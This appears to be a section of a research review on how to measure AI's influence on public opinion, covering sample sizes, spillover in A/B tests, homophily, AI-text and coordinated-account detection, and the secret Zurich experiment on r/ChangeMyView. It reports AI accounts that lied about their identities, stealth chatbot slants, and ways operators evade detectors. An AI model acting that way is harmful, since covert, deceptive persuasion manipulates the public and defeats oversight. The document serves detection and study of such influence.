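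This is weaker evidence than it seems. Advertisements that ran for months would have influenced the polls as well as the result, so only a last-minute effect would show up as a gap between them. In *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did in 2026*, Morris (2026) reports that the final polls had the Democrats ahead by about 9 points nationally, while they were on course to win the House vote by about 14. Morris attributes most of this error to pollsters' models of who would turn out to vote. An advertising effect of a fraction of a point would be too small to detect in an error of that size, whichever side it helped. It is also unknown how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements.

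The advertisements also tested a different kind of persuasion from the laboratory experiments. A video made with AI's help is still an ordinary political advertisement, which viewers can ignore and cannot argue with. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI persuaded people by answering them with large amounts of information in a live conversation. The campaign chatbots were closer to those experiments, so their low reply rates are better evidence for Tadepalli's view than the election result is. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), Republican strategists said that campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had a lot left to try, so results from 2026 may not be a good guide to later elections.

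Others think the evidence is missing partly because measurement is poor. Linch (2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. Linch still gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, and rates current AI's persuasive ability somewhere between that of an average person and an average professional. This estimate covers much more than winning arguments, including building relationships and shaping what a whole society takes for granted.

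Linch also describes a case in which AI was more persuasive on a real forum than in a test. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The model ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum itself, and those accounts reached the 98th percentile of real users at changing people's minds. The accounts lied freely, and one posed as a rape victim. Few laboratories would permit such deception, so experiments may understate what an unscrupulous operator could do.

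But people come to that forum to read counterarguments, so the accounts already had the attention that campaigns struggle to get. The result fits Simon's view that AI persuades well once people are paying attention. It also suggests that AI's influence could grow without the models becoming more persuasive, if more people ask chatbots for political advice.

Tadepalli left out AI that controls a platform and manipulates its recommendations, because the laboratory studies do not measure that kind of influence. But the experiments on X found that such influence affected real users. A platform already has its users' attention and can reach them without anyone passing its message on.

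## Telling that opinion has moved and that AI moved it

To detect that a platform's AI had shifted its users' opinions, somebody would have to notice the shift and then show that the AI caused it. Noticing the shift mostly requires asking enough people what they think. Showing the cause is harder, because someone has to work out what those people would have thought without the AI.

### How many people it takes to see a small effect

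Suppose researchers randomly give half of a sample a slanted chatbot and the other half an ordinary one, then compare the average opinions of the two groups. The averages will differ a little by chance even if the slant does nothing. With n people in each group, the chance difference has a standard deviation of √(2/n), measured in SDs of opinion. By the usual 5% standard, researchers count a difference as real only if it is at least 1.96 times that figure. For an effect to pass this test 80% of the time, it has to be about 2.8 times that figure, which leaves some room for bad luck. Solving for n gives

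people per group ≈ 15.7/δ²

where δ (delta) is the true effect in SDs. The overt conversation about universal basic income (UBI), with an effect of 0.36 SD, needs about 121 people in each group. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion, with an effect of 0.034 SD, needs about 13,600. An effect roughly a tenth as large takes more than a hundred times as many people to detect.

Velez and colleagues measured that effect with only 1,154 people in the stealth group and 1,412 in the comparison group. They could use so few because they had already asked each participant about UBI six times before the stealth persuasion began. Most of the chance difference between two groups comes from disagreements people already have, and researchers can subtract most of that if they know where each person started. The remaining uncertainty, or standard error, was 0.018 SD instead of nearly 0.04. Halving the standard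 error would normally take four times as many people. Even with this precision, a two-sided test would detect a true effect of exactly 0.034 SD only about half the time.

The reduction in sample size depends on how closely people's earlier answers predict their later ones. If the correlation between the two is r, the required sample is 1 − r² times its original size.

| True effect | People per group, no earlier answers | Correlation of 0.7 | Correlation of 0.9 |
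|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD (one overt conversation) | 121 | 62 | 23 |
| 0.17 SD (slanted chatbot in the pilot) | 543 | 277 | 103 |
| 0.034 SD (eight weeks of stealth) | 13,600 | 6,900 | 2,600 |

Many researchers have avoided asking the same question twice, for fear that people would stick to their first answer to seem consistent. In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) compared asking once with asking twice in six studies and found that asking twice tended to give the same results with much greater precision. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of attitudes to automated nuclear weapons that used this method, reports that Clifford et al. found standard errors 20% to 58% lower, which is equivalent to getting the same precision with 36% to 82% fewer people.

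### What polls can pick up

Pollsters usually ask a new sample each time, so they cannot compare each person's answer with an earlier one. If about half the population supports a policy, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer is 50 percentage points, so a change of 1 point is only 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting it reliably takes about 39,000 respondents before the change and another 39,000 after it. Two ordinary polls of 1,000 people each can reliably detect only a change of about 6 points.

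Forty polls a month would supply enough respondents, but polls share errors that do not average out. An error like the 5-point one in the final polls of the 2026 midterms does not distort measurements of change if it stays the same from one poll to the next. But it may change, for example if one side's supporters become less willing to answer pollsters.

Interviewing the same people again helps here too. If only one person in twenty gives a different answer the second time, about 3,900 people are enough to detect a 1-point change. A research institute could run a panel that size, though it would be unusually large. The results would show that opinion had moved, and among whom, but not why.

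### What an ordinary test leaves out

The standard way to find out why is an A/B test, in which a company gives a feature to some randomly chosen users and compares them with the rest. *Graph Cluster Randomization* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2013) compares a good A/B test to observing two parallel universes, one in which everybody has the feature and one in which nobody does. An A/B test works for something like the colour scheme of a search engine, because the colours one user sees don't affect other users. It stops working when users influence each other, because those with the feature and those without it keep hearing from each other.

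Spillover is an effect that treated people pass on to untreated ones. Suppose an AI writing tool directly raises its users' support for a policy by 1 point, and hearing from those users raises anyone's support by up to 2 points, in proportion to how many of the people around them have the tool. If everyone gets the tool, support rises by 3 points. If a random half get it, support rises by 2 points among those with the tool and 1 point among those without it, so the test measures a difference of only 1 point.

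| Users who have the tool | Rise among those without it | Rise among those with it | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| 100% | nobody left to measure | 3.0 | none |

The spillover disappears from the result because it equally reaches users with and without the tool, so changing the share of users who get the tool does not help. In simulations, Trencséni (*Network Effects in Randomized Experiments*, 2026) found that running the test for longer does not help much either. The direct effect appears almost at once, and what users later pass on to each other also reaches both groups.

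Trencséni simulated how much people post on artificial networks of up to a billion users, but the same arithmetic applies to opinions if people respond in proportion to what they hear. If each round of influence passes on a fraction x of the change in the round before, the full effect is 1/(1 − x) times the direct effect, and the test detects only a fraction 1 − x of the full effect. In the example, x is two-thirds, so the test detects a third of the full effect. If x were 0.9, it would detect a tenth. These figures are for networks in which people have similar numbers of friends. If a few users have far more friends than the rest, the same influence per friend produces a larger full effect, and the test misses more of it.

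Testing is harder still when people adopt a behaviour only after enough of their friends have. In Trencséni's simulations, when few users got the feature, the behaviour did not spread far and the test found nearly all of the effect. Above a critical share, the behaviour spread through the whole network, including the comparison group, and the test found almost no effect. A company that looked only at the difference between the groups would conclude that the feature had failed, even though everyone was adopting the behaviour. Trencséni suggests running the test with several shares of users, because a difference that shrinks as the share grows is a sign that the behaviour is spreading to the comparison group.

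Researchers can also measure spillover directly if they know who is connected to whom, as in the Facebook voting experiments. But those experiments required random assignment and a map of users' friendships, and few people outside Facebook could have obtained either.

### Randomising whole communities

Ugander and colleagues proposed dividing the network into clusters of people who are mostly connected to each other, then tossing a coin for each cluster to decide whether everyone in it gets the feature or no one does. Someone whose friends all have the feature experiences roughly what they would if everyone had it. If a company instead tosses a coin for each user, a person with ten friends has a 1 in 2,048 (1 in 2¹¹) chance that all eleven of them get the feature. If all eleven are in the same cluster, the chance is 1 in 2.

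Some friendships cross the boundaries of real clusters, so the test underestimates the effect. In the example above, where the true effect is 3 points, Trencséni's formula gives a test result of 2.5 points if nine-tenths of friendships are within clusters, and 1.5 if half are.

*Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (Min, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two parallel experiments by the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, which tested the same set of changes meant to encourage people to share videos. The company divided about 370 million users into 73,340 clusters. When Kuaishou assigned users individually, the changes appeared to increase sharing by 7.8%. When it assigned whole clusters, the increase was 26.6%. Even the larger figure may be too low, since more than half of all shares went to people outside the sharer's cluster. Sharing is an extreme case, because receiving a video from a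 friend obviously prompts people to send one back, and spillover in political opinion could be much weaker. But the comparison shows that even a competent company can underestimate a group effect by a factor of three or more if it uses the standard method of assigning users individually.

The drawback of clusters is that people in the same community tend to think alike, so each additional person from a community adds less information. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the usual correction, which is to divide the number of people by

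1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of people in each cluster and ICC, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike they are. If researchers study 1,000 people in 10 communities of 100, and the ICC is 0.05, they have to divide by 5.95. Their sample carries only as much information as about 168 people assigned individually. Interviewing ten times as many people in the same ten communities would raise this only to 196, whereas 1,000 people in 100 communities of ten would be worth about 690. The number of communities matters much more than the number of people in each.

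Detecting the stealth chatbot's effect of 0.034 SD in communities of 100, without earlier measurements, would take about 81,000 people in each group, or about 810 communities. Larger communities contain more of the spillover, but there are fewer of them to randomise. *Differences-in-Neighbors for Network Interference in Experiments* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance, which applies whether researchers group people by friendship or by geography. Some companies instead switch a feature on for everyone in randomly chosen periods and off in the others. This suits delivery prices better than opinions, because people do not return to their old views as soon as the feature is switched off.

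### When everyone gets the AI at once

All these designs need a comparison group that does not have the AI. When a company gives a tool to every user on the same day, or a chatbot's slant changes worldwide overnight, no such group exists. Researchers can compare opinion before and after, but that comparison also includes the effects of everything else that happened in the meantime.

Small effects make this worse. Trencséni examined a method that avoids the spillover problem by comparing the whole population's average before and during a test. In the earlier example, giving the tool to 10% of users raises average support by 0.3 points, and multiplying by ten gives the correct full effect of 3 points. But if a news story raises support by another 0.3 points in the same weeks, the estimate doubles to 6 points. An A/B test avoids this error because the news reaches both groups, but it measures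 only the direct effect.

Comparing people who use the AI with people who don't is no better, because they chose whether to use it and may already have differed. People who avoid it also hear from those who use it. Comparing countries leaves very few cases, and countries differ in many ways besides their access to a chatbot. Withdrawing the AI doesn't settle the question either, because opinion may move back for other reasons, and in some simulations the shift persisted after the AI agents had left.

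A company could create a temporary control group by releasing a tool to different regions in a random order. The regions still waiting would show how opinion changed without the tool. This requires little more than a slower release, but only the company can do it, and the comparison ends once the last region has the tool.

### Influence or similarity

Without an experiment, researchers may look for traces of influence in the data. Suppose people who often read AI-edited posts become keener on AI in schools, and their friends do too. The opinion may have spread from one person to the next, but the friends may also be the sort of people who would have changed their minds anyway, or they may all have read the same newspaper article.

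Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, called one version of this the reflection problem. A researcher sees that people in a group behave like the group's average and wants to know whether the average influences them. But the average is made up of those same people, so it would match their behaviour even if it had no influence on them, much as a mirror image moves with the person in front of it. Manski showed that the researcher cannot answer this without prior information about which group each person belongs to, and that even this is not always enough.

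Following individual friendships over time usually fails to show whether one friend influenced the other. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) explains why with the example of two friends, Joey and Ian, who both jump off a bridge. Ian might jump because Joey's example inspired him. But they might also have become friends because both love thrills, or the bridge might be falling down. Restraining Joey would help to keep Ian on the bridge only if Joey's example matters.

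Similar people tend to become friends, which is called homophily. When nobody has recorded the trait that friends share, homophily can look like influence. Suppose Joey and Ian became friends partly because they have a similar love of thrills. Joey's past behaviour is a clue to how much he loves thrills, and so to how much Ian does. It therefore helps predict what Ian will do next, even if neither influences the other. Shalizi and Thomas proved that in this situation no analysis of the observed data can separate influence from similarity without strong extra assumptions. Controlling for Ian's own past behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because it reveals his love of thrills only imperfectly.

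Shalizi and Thomas also tested a way around this problem that uses one-sided friendships. If Ian considers Joey a friend but Joey doesn't consider Ian one, we would expect Joey to influence Ian more than Ian influences Joey, whereas similarity should work equally in both directions. Other researchers had used this kind of asymmetry as evidence that obesity spreads between friends. But when Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network in which nobody influenced anybody, the asymmetry still appeared.

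Detailed records help up to a point. One study of an online service, which Shalizi and Thomas consider among the more sophisticated, matched users on 46 characteristics before comparing those whose friends had adopted the service with those whose friends had not. Any other trait that affected both friendship and adoption could still have made it look as if friends had influenced each other. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both have recently been injured, and who then both gain weight. A researcher who knew about the injuries would not mistake this for influence, but a social network's records would be unlikely to include them.

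The difficulty applies equally to claims that AI has changed a community's opinions and to claims that it has not. For instance, if people who dislike a slant leave the platform, the average opinion there will move towards the slant even if nobody has changed their mind.

### Who is in a position to know

Influence on an individual is no easier to detect, since one person's change of mind has no control group either. The weaker the influence, the less an experiment reveals about any particular person. If 30 people in 100 would take the chatbot's side anyway (an invented figure), an overt conversation with the effect that Velez and colleagues measured would raise this to 51. Assuming it drove nobody away, 21 of those 51 took its side because of the conversation, so there is a 41% chance that it changed the mind of any one of them. With the stealth chatbot's estimated effect, 31 people would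 take its side, and the chance would be about 3%. A large enough experiment could still detect that one extra supporter in every hundred, but even a complete record of a voter's conversations could hardly show that the stealth chatbot had changed that voter's mind.

A company that runs an AI system can easily do such an experiment by keeping a holdout group, which is a set of users from whom it withholds a feature to measure the feature's effect. If a platform with 100 million users withheld a feature from a random million of them and could measure everybody's opinion, it could detect a direct effect of about 0.003 SD. That is too small for any user to feel, and less than a tenth of the stealth chatbot's effect.

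A holdout of scattered individuals would miss the spillover, so the company would do better to hold out whole communities. With clusters like Kuaishou's, a 1% holdout would contain about 730 communities. If these were equal in size and the intracluster correlation were 0.05, the company could detect a shift as small as about 0.023 SD in everyone else, which is still smaller than the stealth effect.

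Kuaishou's own results suggest that this is realistic, at least for behaviour. In its cluster experiment, the changes to sharing increased the number of users who were still active a week later by 0.13%, or 13 more for every 10,000 who would have stayed anyway. Using data from before the experiment made the estimates much more precise. In one analysis after 28 days, the plain comparison gave a range from a 0.32% decrease to a 0.66% increase. Min and colleagues adjusted for what users had done earlier and narrowed the range to an increase of between 0.001% and 0.244%. Such adjustments are routine in the industry, and *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* proposed refinements to them in 2015.

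Companies measure retention because they earn money from it. They have less reason to find out whether a writing tool has changed users' opinions on basic income, which would require surveying users or inferring their opinions from their posts. A company that did find an effect might not disclose it.

People outside an AI company can more easily check what its AI says than how it has affected public opinion. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so auditors who regularly ask the same questions could notice when the answers become more political. Some changes are obvious without an audit. In May 2025, users quickly noticed when Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball. A slant that affects many topics should also be easier to find than one confined to a single policy.

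An audit shows that an AI is slanted, but estimating the effect on opinion also requires knowing how many people received the slanted answers. Only the company has good figures on this, although it may publish some. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of 250,000 US conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Researchers could combine figures like these with the effects measured in experiments to estimate how far a known slant would move average opinion. They can also estimate how much of the text on a platform is AI-generated. Both methods indicate people's exposure, but neither measures its effect on them.

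How easily influence on a group can be detected therefore depends mainly on who holds the data. A company with a holdout group can measure a shift of a fraction of a point and show that its own AI caused it, which nobody can do for a single person's change of mind. A pollster would miss the same shift, and an academic who noticed it could seldom prove what caused it.

European regulators have begun to narrow this gap. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The designation requires OpenAI to assess risks, submit to independent audits and provide access to data (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI had until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated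 under the DSA*). But the designation covers only ChatGPT's retrieval of information, not its conversation (Stan, 2026, *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*), so a slant in ordinary conversation may fall outside it. Access to records also doesn't give researchers a control group. Outside researchers would learn much more if companies had to withhold major changes from some communities and publish how they compared with the rest.

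## Finding AI-written text and coordinated accounts

People outside an AI company can rarely measure how its AI has affected people's opinions, but they can look for text the AI wrote and for accounts that secretly work together. It is usually hard to tell whether AI wrote a particular short post, but it can be much easier to estimate how much of a large body of text AI wrote or edited, even when nobody can say which parts.

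### Readers and single posts

Most readers do little better than chance at identifying AI-written text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-made content from human work. Of 24 results for text, only two were clearly better than chance. In one study, 565 people judged whether social media accounts belonged to bots or humans, and did about as well as chance.

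Being on guard may help. In one of the two exceptions, people who knew they might be talking to a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people who did not know, although the study had only 21 participants. Experience may help too. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which people who used language models for writing every day identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. A large forum probably has a few such readers, even if most members would notice nothing.

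Posts that a person drafts and an AI then improves are especially hard to detect. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) showed 214 people four posts each, three of which an AI had altered. Participants judged 49% of the posts correctly. When unsure, they tended to assume that a human had written the post, which may partly explain the low score, since most of the posts were altered.

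On average, the alterations did not detectably change how trustworthy people found the posts. More detailed instructions to the AI made posts seem more trustworthy, but also made the alterations easier to spot. The instruction that raised ratings most told the AI to add an idea that was not in the original post, so readers gave the author more credit for something the AI had made up.

### Why short posts defeat detectors

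Many automatic detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model and average the results. AI text tends to be more predictable, but a single word is weak evidence, so the detector needs enough words for chance variation to cancel out. If the average difference between human and AI text halves, the detector needs about four times as many words.

In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) tested three freely available AI-text detectors on passages of different lengths, setting each to wrongly flag 5% of human passages. The best detector caught 11% of AI passages of 10 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), 22% at 50 tokens and 59% at 200.

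Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts of about 50 tokens, and AI wrote 100 of them. The best detector would flag about 22 of the AI posts and 45 of the human ones, so two-thirds of the flagged posts would be human-written. The results are worse if the detector is set for longer text. When Janga and Zhan set this detector using 200-token passages and applied it to 10-token ones, it flagged 29% of the human passages.

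Commercial detectors can be far more accurate than open-source ones. In a comparison by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago, open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text, while Pangram, a commercial detector, made almost no errors (BFI, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, 2025). Pangram's error rates were generally below 1% even on short texts, according to The Decoder. Two other commercial detectors performed poorly on very short samples.

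These results are for text that a model wrote without imitating a particular writer. The research organisation Epoch AI also tested three commercial detectors on text in which a model imitated a specific author. The Decoder reports that the detectors missed at most 0.7% of the plain AI text but did much worse on the imitations. One also wrongly flagged 19 of 495 human passages. Detectors that catch careless spammers may therefore miss someone who gives each account a convincing writing style.

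### Judging the account instead of the post

Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, had language models imitate thousands of real Reddit and Telegram users, then trained detectors on the resulting posts. They measured performance by the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen AI post as more likely to be AI-written than a randomly chosen human one. That chance is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

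The best detector scored 0.97 on imitations like those in its training data. On posts from real Twitter bots, which it had never seen, the best score was 0.72. Every detector improved when the researchers judged whole accounts by averaging the scores of all their posts.

| Detector | Single posts by real bots | Whole accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars, an existing detector | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| GECScore, an existing detector | 0.59 | 0.81 |
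| mBERT, trained on the imitations | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The third detector's score rose to about 0.97 with 20 posts. If the detector's errors on different posts were independent and normally distributed, averaging 20 posts would have raised the score above 0.99. The actual gain was a little smaller, presumably because a person whose style looks artificial in one post tends to look artificial in others.

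However, the Twitter bots were easy to detect. An earlier team had found them because their own posts revealed that they were bots, and had collected them before AI writing reached its current quality. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that their detectors may do much worse against newer bots. They also found that text was harder to detect when it came from larger models or from models given examples of a user's replies in similar discussions.

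### Estimating a share without labelling anything

Counting the posts that a detector flags can overstate how much of a forum's text comes from AI. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of human posts, a forum with no AI text would appear to be 5% AI. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, avoided this problem by estimating the share directly, without deciding who wrote any particular document.

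They treated the text as a mixture

(1 − α)P + αQ

Here P is the pattern of word use in human text, Q is the pattern in AI text, and α (alpha) is the share of text that AI wrote or substantially modified. Researchers can measure P from text written before ChatGPT existed and Q from text that a language model writes for the same task, which leaves α as the only unknown.

Suppose an adjective appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of AI sentences, and in 2% of the sentences in a new collection. If none of the collection came from AI, we would expect 1%, and each percentage point of AI sentences adds 0.1 points to that. About 10% of the sentences must therefore have come from AI.

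This method doesn't reveal which sentences the AI wrote. Of the 200 sentences with the adjective, about 55% would be AI text (0.1 × 0.11 / 0.02), so accusing their writers of using AI would be wrong about 45% of the time. Most of the AI sentences don't contain the adjective, so they would be missed. Yet the estimate for the whole collection has a margin of error of only about ±3 percentage points. With a collection of 100 sentences, the margin would be about ±27 points, too wide to be useful.

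Liang and colleagues used all non-technical adjectives instead of one. For each sentence, they calculated how probable its set of adjectives would be if a human had written it and if an AI had. They then found the maximum likelihood estimate of α, which is the value that makes the whole collection most probable.

The researchers tested the method on mixtures of human and AI reviews of scientific papers in known proportions. Its estimates of the AI-written share were within 1.8 percentage points of the true figure for reviews from the conference used in training, and within 2.4 points for other conferences. The best of the detectors that label each text separately was off by up to 6.2 points for the training conference and 11.2 points for the others.

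The method estimated that AI had substantially modified about 10.6% of the sentences in reviews for ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, compared with 1.6% in the previous year's reviews, nearly all of which were written before ChatGPT. Reviews for journals in the Nature group showed no significant increase. The estimate was higher for reviews submitted within three days of the deadline. When the researchers had ChatGPT correct only typos and grammar in older reviews, the estimate barely rose, so light proofreading probably doesn't explain the ICLR result.

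The method depends on choosing the right comparison texts. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, applied a version of it to scientific abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. When they used one standard of human writing for all countries and fields, the estimated AI share averaged 4.4% overall and 17% in economics and management, because scholars in some fields already wrote in a style that resembled AI text. Separate standards for each country and field made the false estimates much more uniform, though the average stayed at 4% to 5%. Studies of online communities would face the same problem, since a forum of lawyers might look more AI-written than a forum of football fans. It is therefore safer to compare each community with its own past than with other communities.

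### Words that suddenly became common

The mixture method also requires guessing which models people used and what they asked for. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) avoids this by adapting a method from epidemiology. Epidemiologists estimated the toll of Covid-19 by comparing the number of deaths with the number expected without the pandemic. Kobak and colleagues compared how often words appeared in 15 million biomedical abstracts with how often they would have expected them to appear without LLMs.

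They used the trend from 2021 to 2022 to predict how often each word would appear in 2024. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as predicted. "Potential" was already common, so its relative increase was small, but the share of abstracts containing it was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted. Nearly all the words that surged in 2024 were matters of style, whereas earlier surges had mostly involved words for new subjects, such as "Zika" or "pandemic".

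Kobak and colleagues combined many such words and concluded that AI had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. This is a minimum because an AI can edit an abstract without adding any of these words. They also point out that the method cannot identify which abstracts AI processed.

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) gives a closer estimate of the share of abstracts written with AI help. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", when the earlier trend predicted 33%. The 17-point gap is one lower bound on the AI share, but it misses any AI-edited abstracts among the 33% that would have contained the word anyway. Among the other 67%, about a quarter gained the word (17/67), so the AI share must be at least 25%.

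With the best sets of words, the estimate for December 2025 rose to 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers. A single edited section can be enough to make a paper count, so the 89% doesn't measure how much of biomedical research AI wrote. For random passages of about 255 words, the estimate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections.

These estimates become less reliable over time because the trend from before ChatGPT becomes outdated. People may also start using words that AI often uses, or avoid them so they don't look as if they used AI. Holzwarth and colleagues think such changes are smaller and slower than the direct effect of AI editing.

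### From writing to speech

People speaking without a script can't paste in an AI's words, so a change in their vocabulary suggests that they have picked up new habits of speech. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for such changes in 824,634 podcast episodes of unscripted conversation. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, the researchers combined the frequencies of other words whose use had followed a similar pattern before its release.

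Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, people used "delve" about 44% more than expected in science and technology podcasts, but slightly less than expected in sports podcasts. Its use in science and technology podcasts later fell below the expected level, around the time that "delve" became widely known as a sign of AI writing, although "boast" and "meticulous" stayed more common than expected.

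The researchers also tested the effect directly by having 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. This shows that AI can change people's choice of words for at least a few minutes, but not that AI caused the change in podcasts.

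*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a smaller increase in unscripted speech of the words AI uses especially often, and no significant increase for "delve". It notes that some of these words may have been becoming popular anyway, and that AI may have sped up the change.

If AI did cause the changes in speech, it altered a group's habits without anyone intending it, and nobody could say which speakers would have talked differently otherwise. But a scientist who says "delve" hasn't necessarily changed any belief, and a paper that AI has edited may reach the same conclusion as it would have without AI. An AI could also slant an argument using only ordinary words. Vocabulary can show that AI text is present, or that people have been exposed to it. Finding a slant requires a different tool, such as the stance classifiers that Tsirtsis and colleagues used, and measuring the slant's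 effect requires asking people what they think.

### Linking accounts to one operator

An operator with many accounts can be easier to find from what the accounts do than from how they write. Coordination detection looks for accounts that behave improbably alike. Researchers choose a behaviour, such as sharing links or posting at certain times, and measure how similar each pair of accounts is. They discard pairs that are no more similar than independent accounts could be by chance. They then draw the remaining pairs as a network and look for clusters of accounts with many connections to each other.

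Suppose 100,000 accounts each share 20 links a week, picked at random from 10,000. The probability that two particular accounts have at least five links in common is about 1 in 3.5 billion. But there are about five billion pairs of accounts, so one or two pairs would probably share that many by chance. Requiring six links in common makes even one such pair unlikely. A cluster of 30 accounts in which nearly every pair shares that many links would be practically impossible by chance.

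Real people don't choose links at random, however. Fans of the same singer share the same interviews, and members of a campaign group may all post on the morning of a vote because someone asked them to. So researchers must compare accounts with others that have similar interests, and even then similarity doesn't prove deception. Schroeder and colleagues say it is hard to distinguish malicious AI coordination from genuine grassroots activity, which also tends to come in bursts.

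AI makes coordination harder to detect because it can give each account its own style, interests and schedule. Older detectors caught bots that posted identical text or posted at the same time. He et al. describe how accounts can coordinate even when each one behaves normally on its own.

Coordinated accounts can be detected by their behavior even when their writing is varied. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examined a social network for AI agents where four accounts had written 32% of all comments. Each account's comments were more varied than a typical account's, so a search for repetitive text would have suggested that the four were independent. But they worked through the same posts in order, commenting in rapid succession, and this and other evidence led the researchers to conclude that one person ran them all. This was a fairly easy case, since accounts that write a third of a site's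 comments are hard to overlook.

A more careful operator would leave fewer traces, but probably couldn't avoid all similarity between accounts. To create an appearance of agreement, the accounts have to support the same position where the same readers will see it. Timing, shared targets and connections between accounts may therefore remain useful evidence even when the writing provides none. Platforms have the best data on all of these. Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms monitor for coordination continuously and allow public audits. They don't expect this to stop every operation, but aim to make operations more expensive and more likely to be caught.

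AI companies can sometimes detect an operation before its posts appear. If one customer asks a chatbot for hundreds of comments in different voices, the company can connect the comments even if they look unrelated on a social media platform. Some companies publish threat reports about the operations they find. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) notes that these reports describe attempts to generate comments and fake personas even for campaigns that attracted little attention, like the five in OpenAI's first report, from 2024.

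Those early failures are weak evidence about what operators can do with current models. An operator can also download an open-weight model and run it privately, so no AI company sees the requests. These reports measure reach by how many people saw or repeated a message, which is a poor measure of how many believed it.

### The secret experiment on r/ChangeMyView

The University of Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView gives some idea of whether people notice hidden AI accounts in a real discussion. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers used 34 accounts to post more than 1,500 AI-written comments. For each discussion, language models wrote 16 possible replies, another model chose the best, and an account posted it after a random delay. Some replies drew on the user's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from their earlier posts.

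The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers, who contacted them on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. They told the forum's members on 26 April, though some members may have had suspicions earlier. Moderators and users objected, Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

Half of the comments had more than 226 words, which should be enough for a good commercial detector, so their length probably didn't protect them from detection. But readers had little chance to see a pattern, because the 1,532 comments that Reddit later allowed the moderators to release were spread over 1,515 discussions. Hardly anyone would have seen two of the accounts in the same discussion, and a search for accounts that often commented together would have found little.

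Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to classify the released comments, and human annotators checked some of the classifications. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity or personal experience, such as a profession or a past trauma. It appealed to outside sources in 75% and to first-hand experience in 65%. It disagreed with or corrected the other person in 93%, often while also conceding something.

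Earlier studies of the forum had found that most human counter-arguments make no claim to authority, and that people express agreement and disagreement about equally often. Those studies covered other discussions, so some of the difference may come from the topics or from how the researchers classified comments, but the contrast is large. A single comment would have given readers little reason for suspicion, because many people cite a study or mention their job in an argument. It looks strange only when almost every comment from a group of accounts does so.

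## What persuasion evaluations measure and what they miss

Governments, academics and AI companies now regularly run controlled tests to find out how AI influences people. These tests are safer than secret experiments on public forums. Nearly all of them randomise individuals, each of whom interacts with the AI alone.

### The main evaluations

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a research programme on AI persuasion. Its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes dozens of studies over two years, with more than 80,000 participants. These include the three experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which AISI says covered more than 700 political issues.

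Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, explained why the institute relies on randomised trials. An automated test can find persuasive arguments in a model's replies, but their effect depends on the reader, the reader's existing views and the context. Gausen also reported that in the institute's longer studies, some people sought more companionship from AI while enjoying it less. Those studies concern people's relationships with AI rather than with other people.

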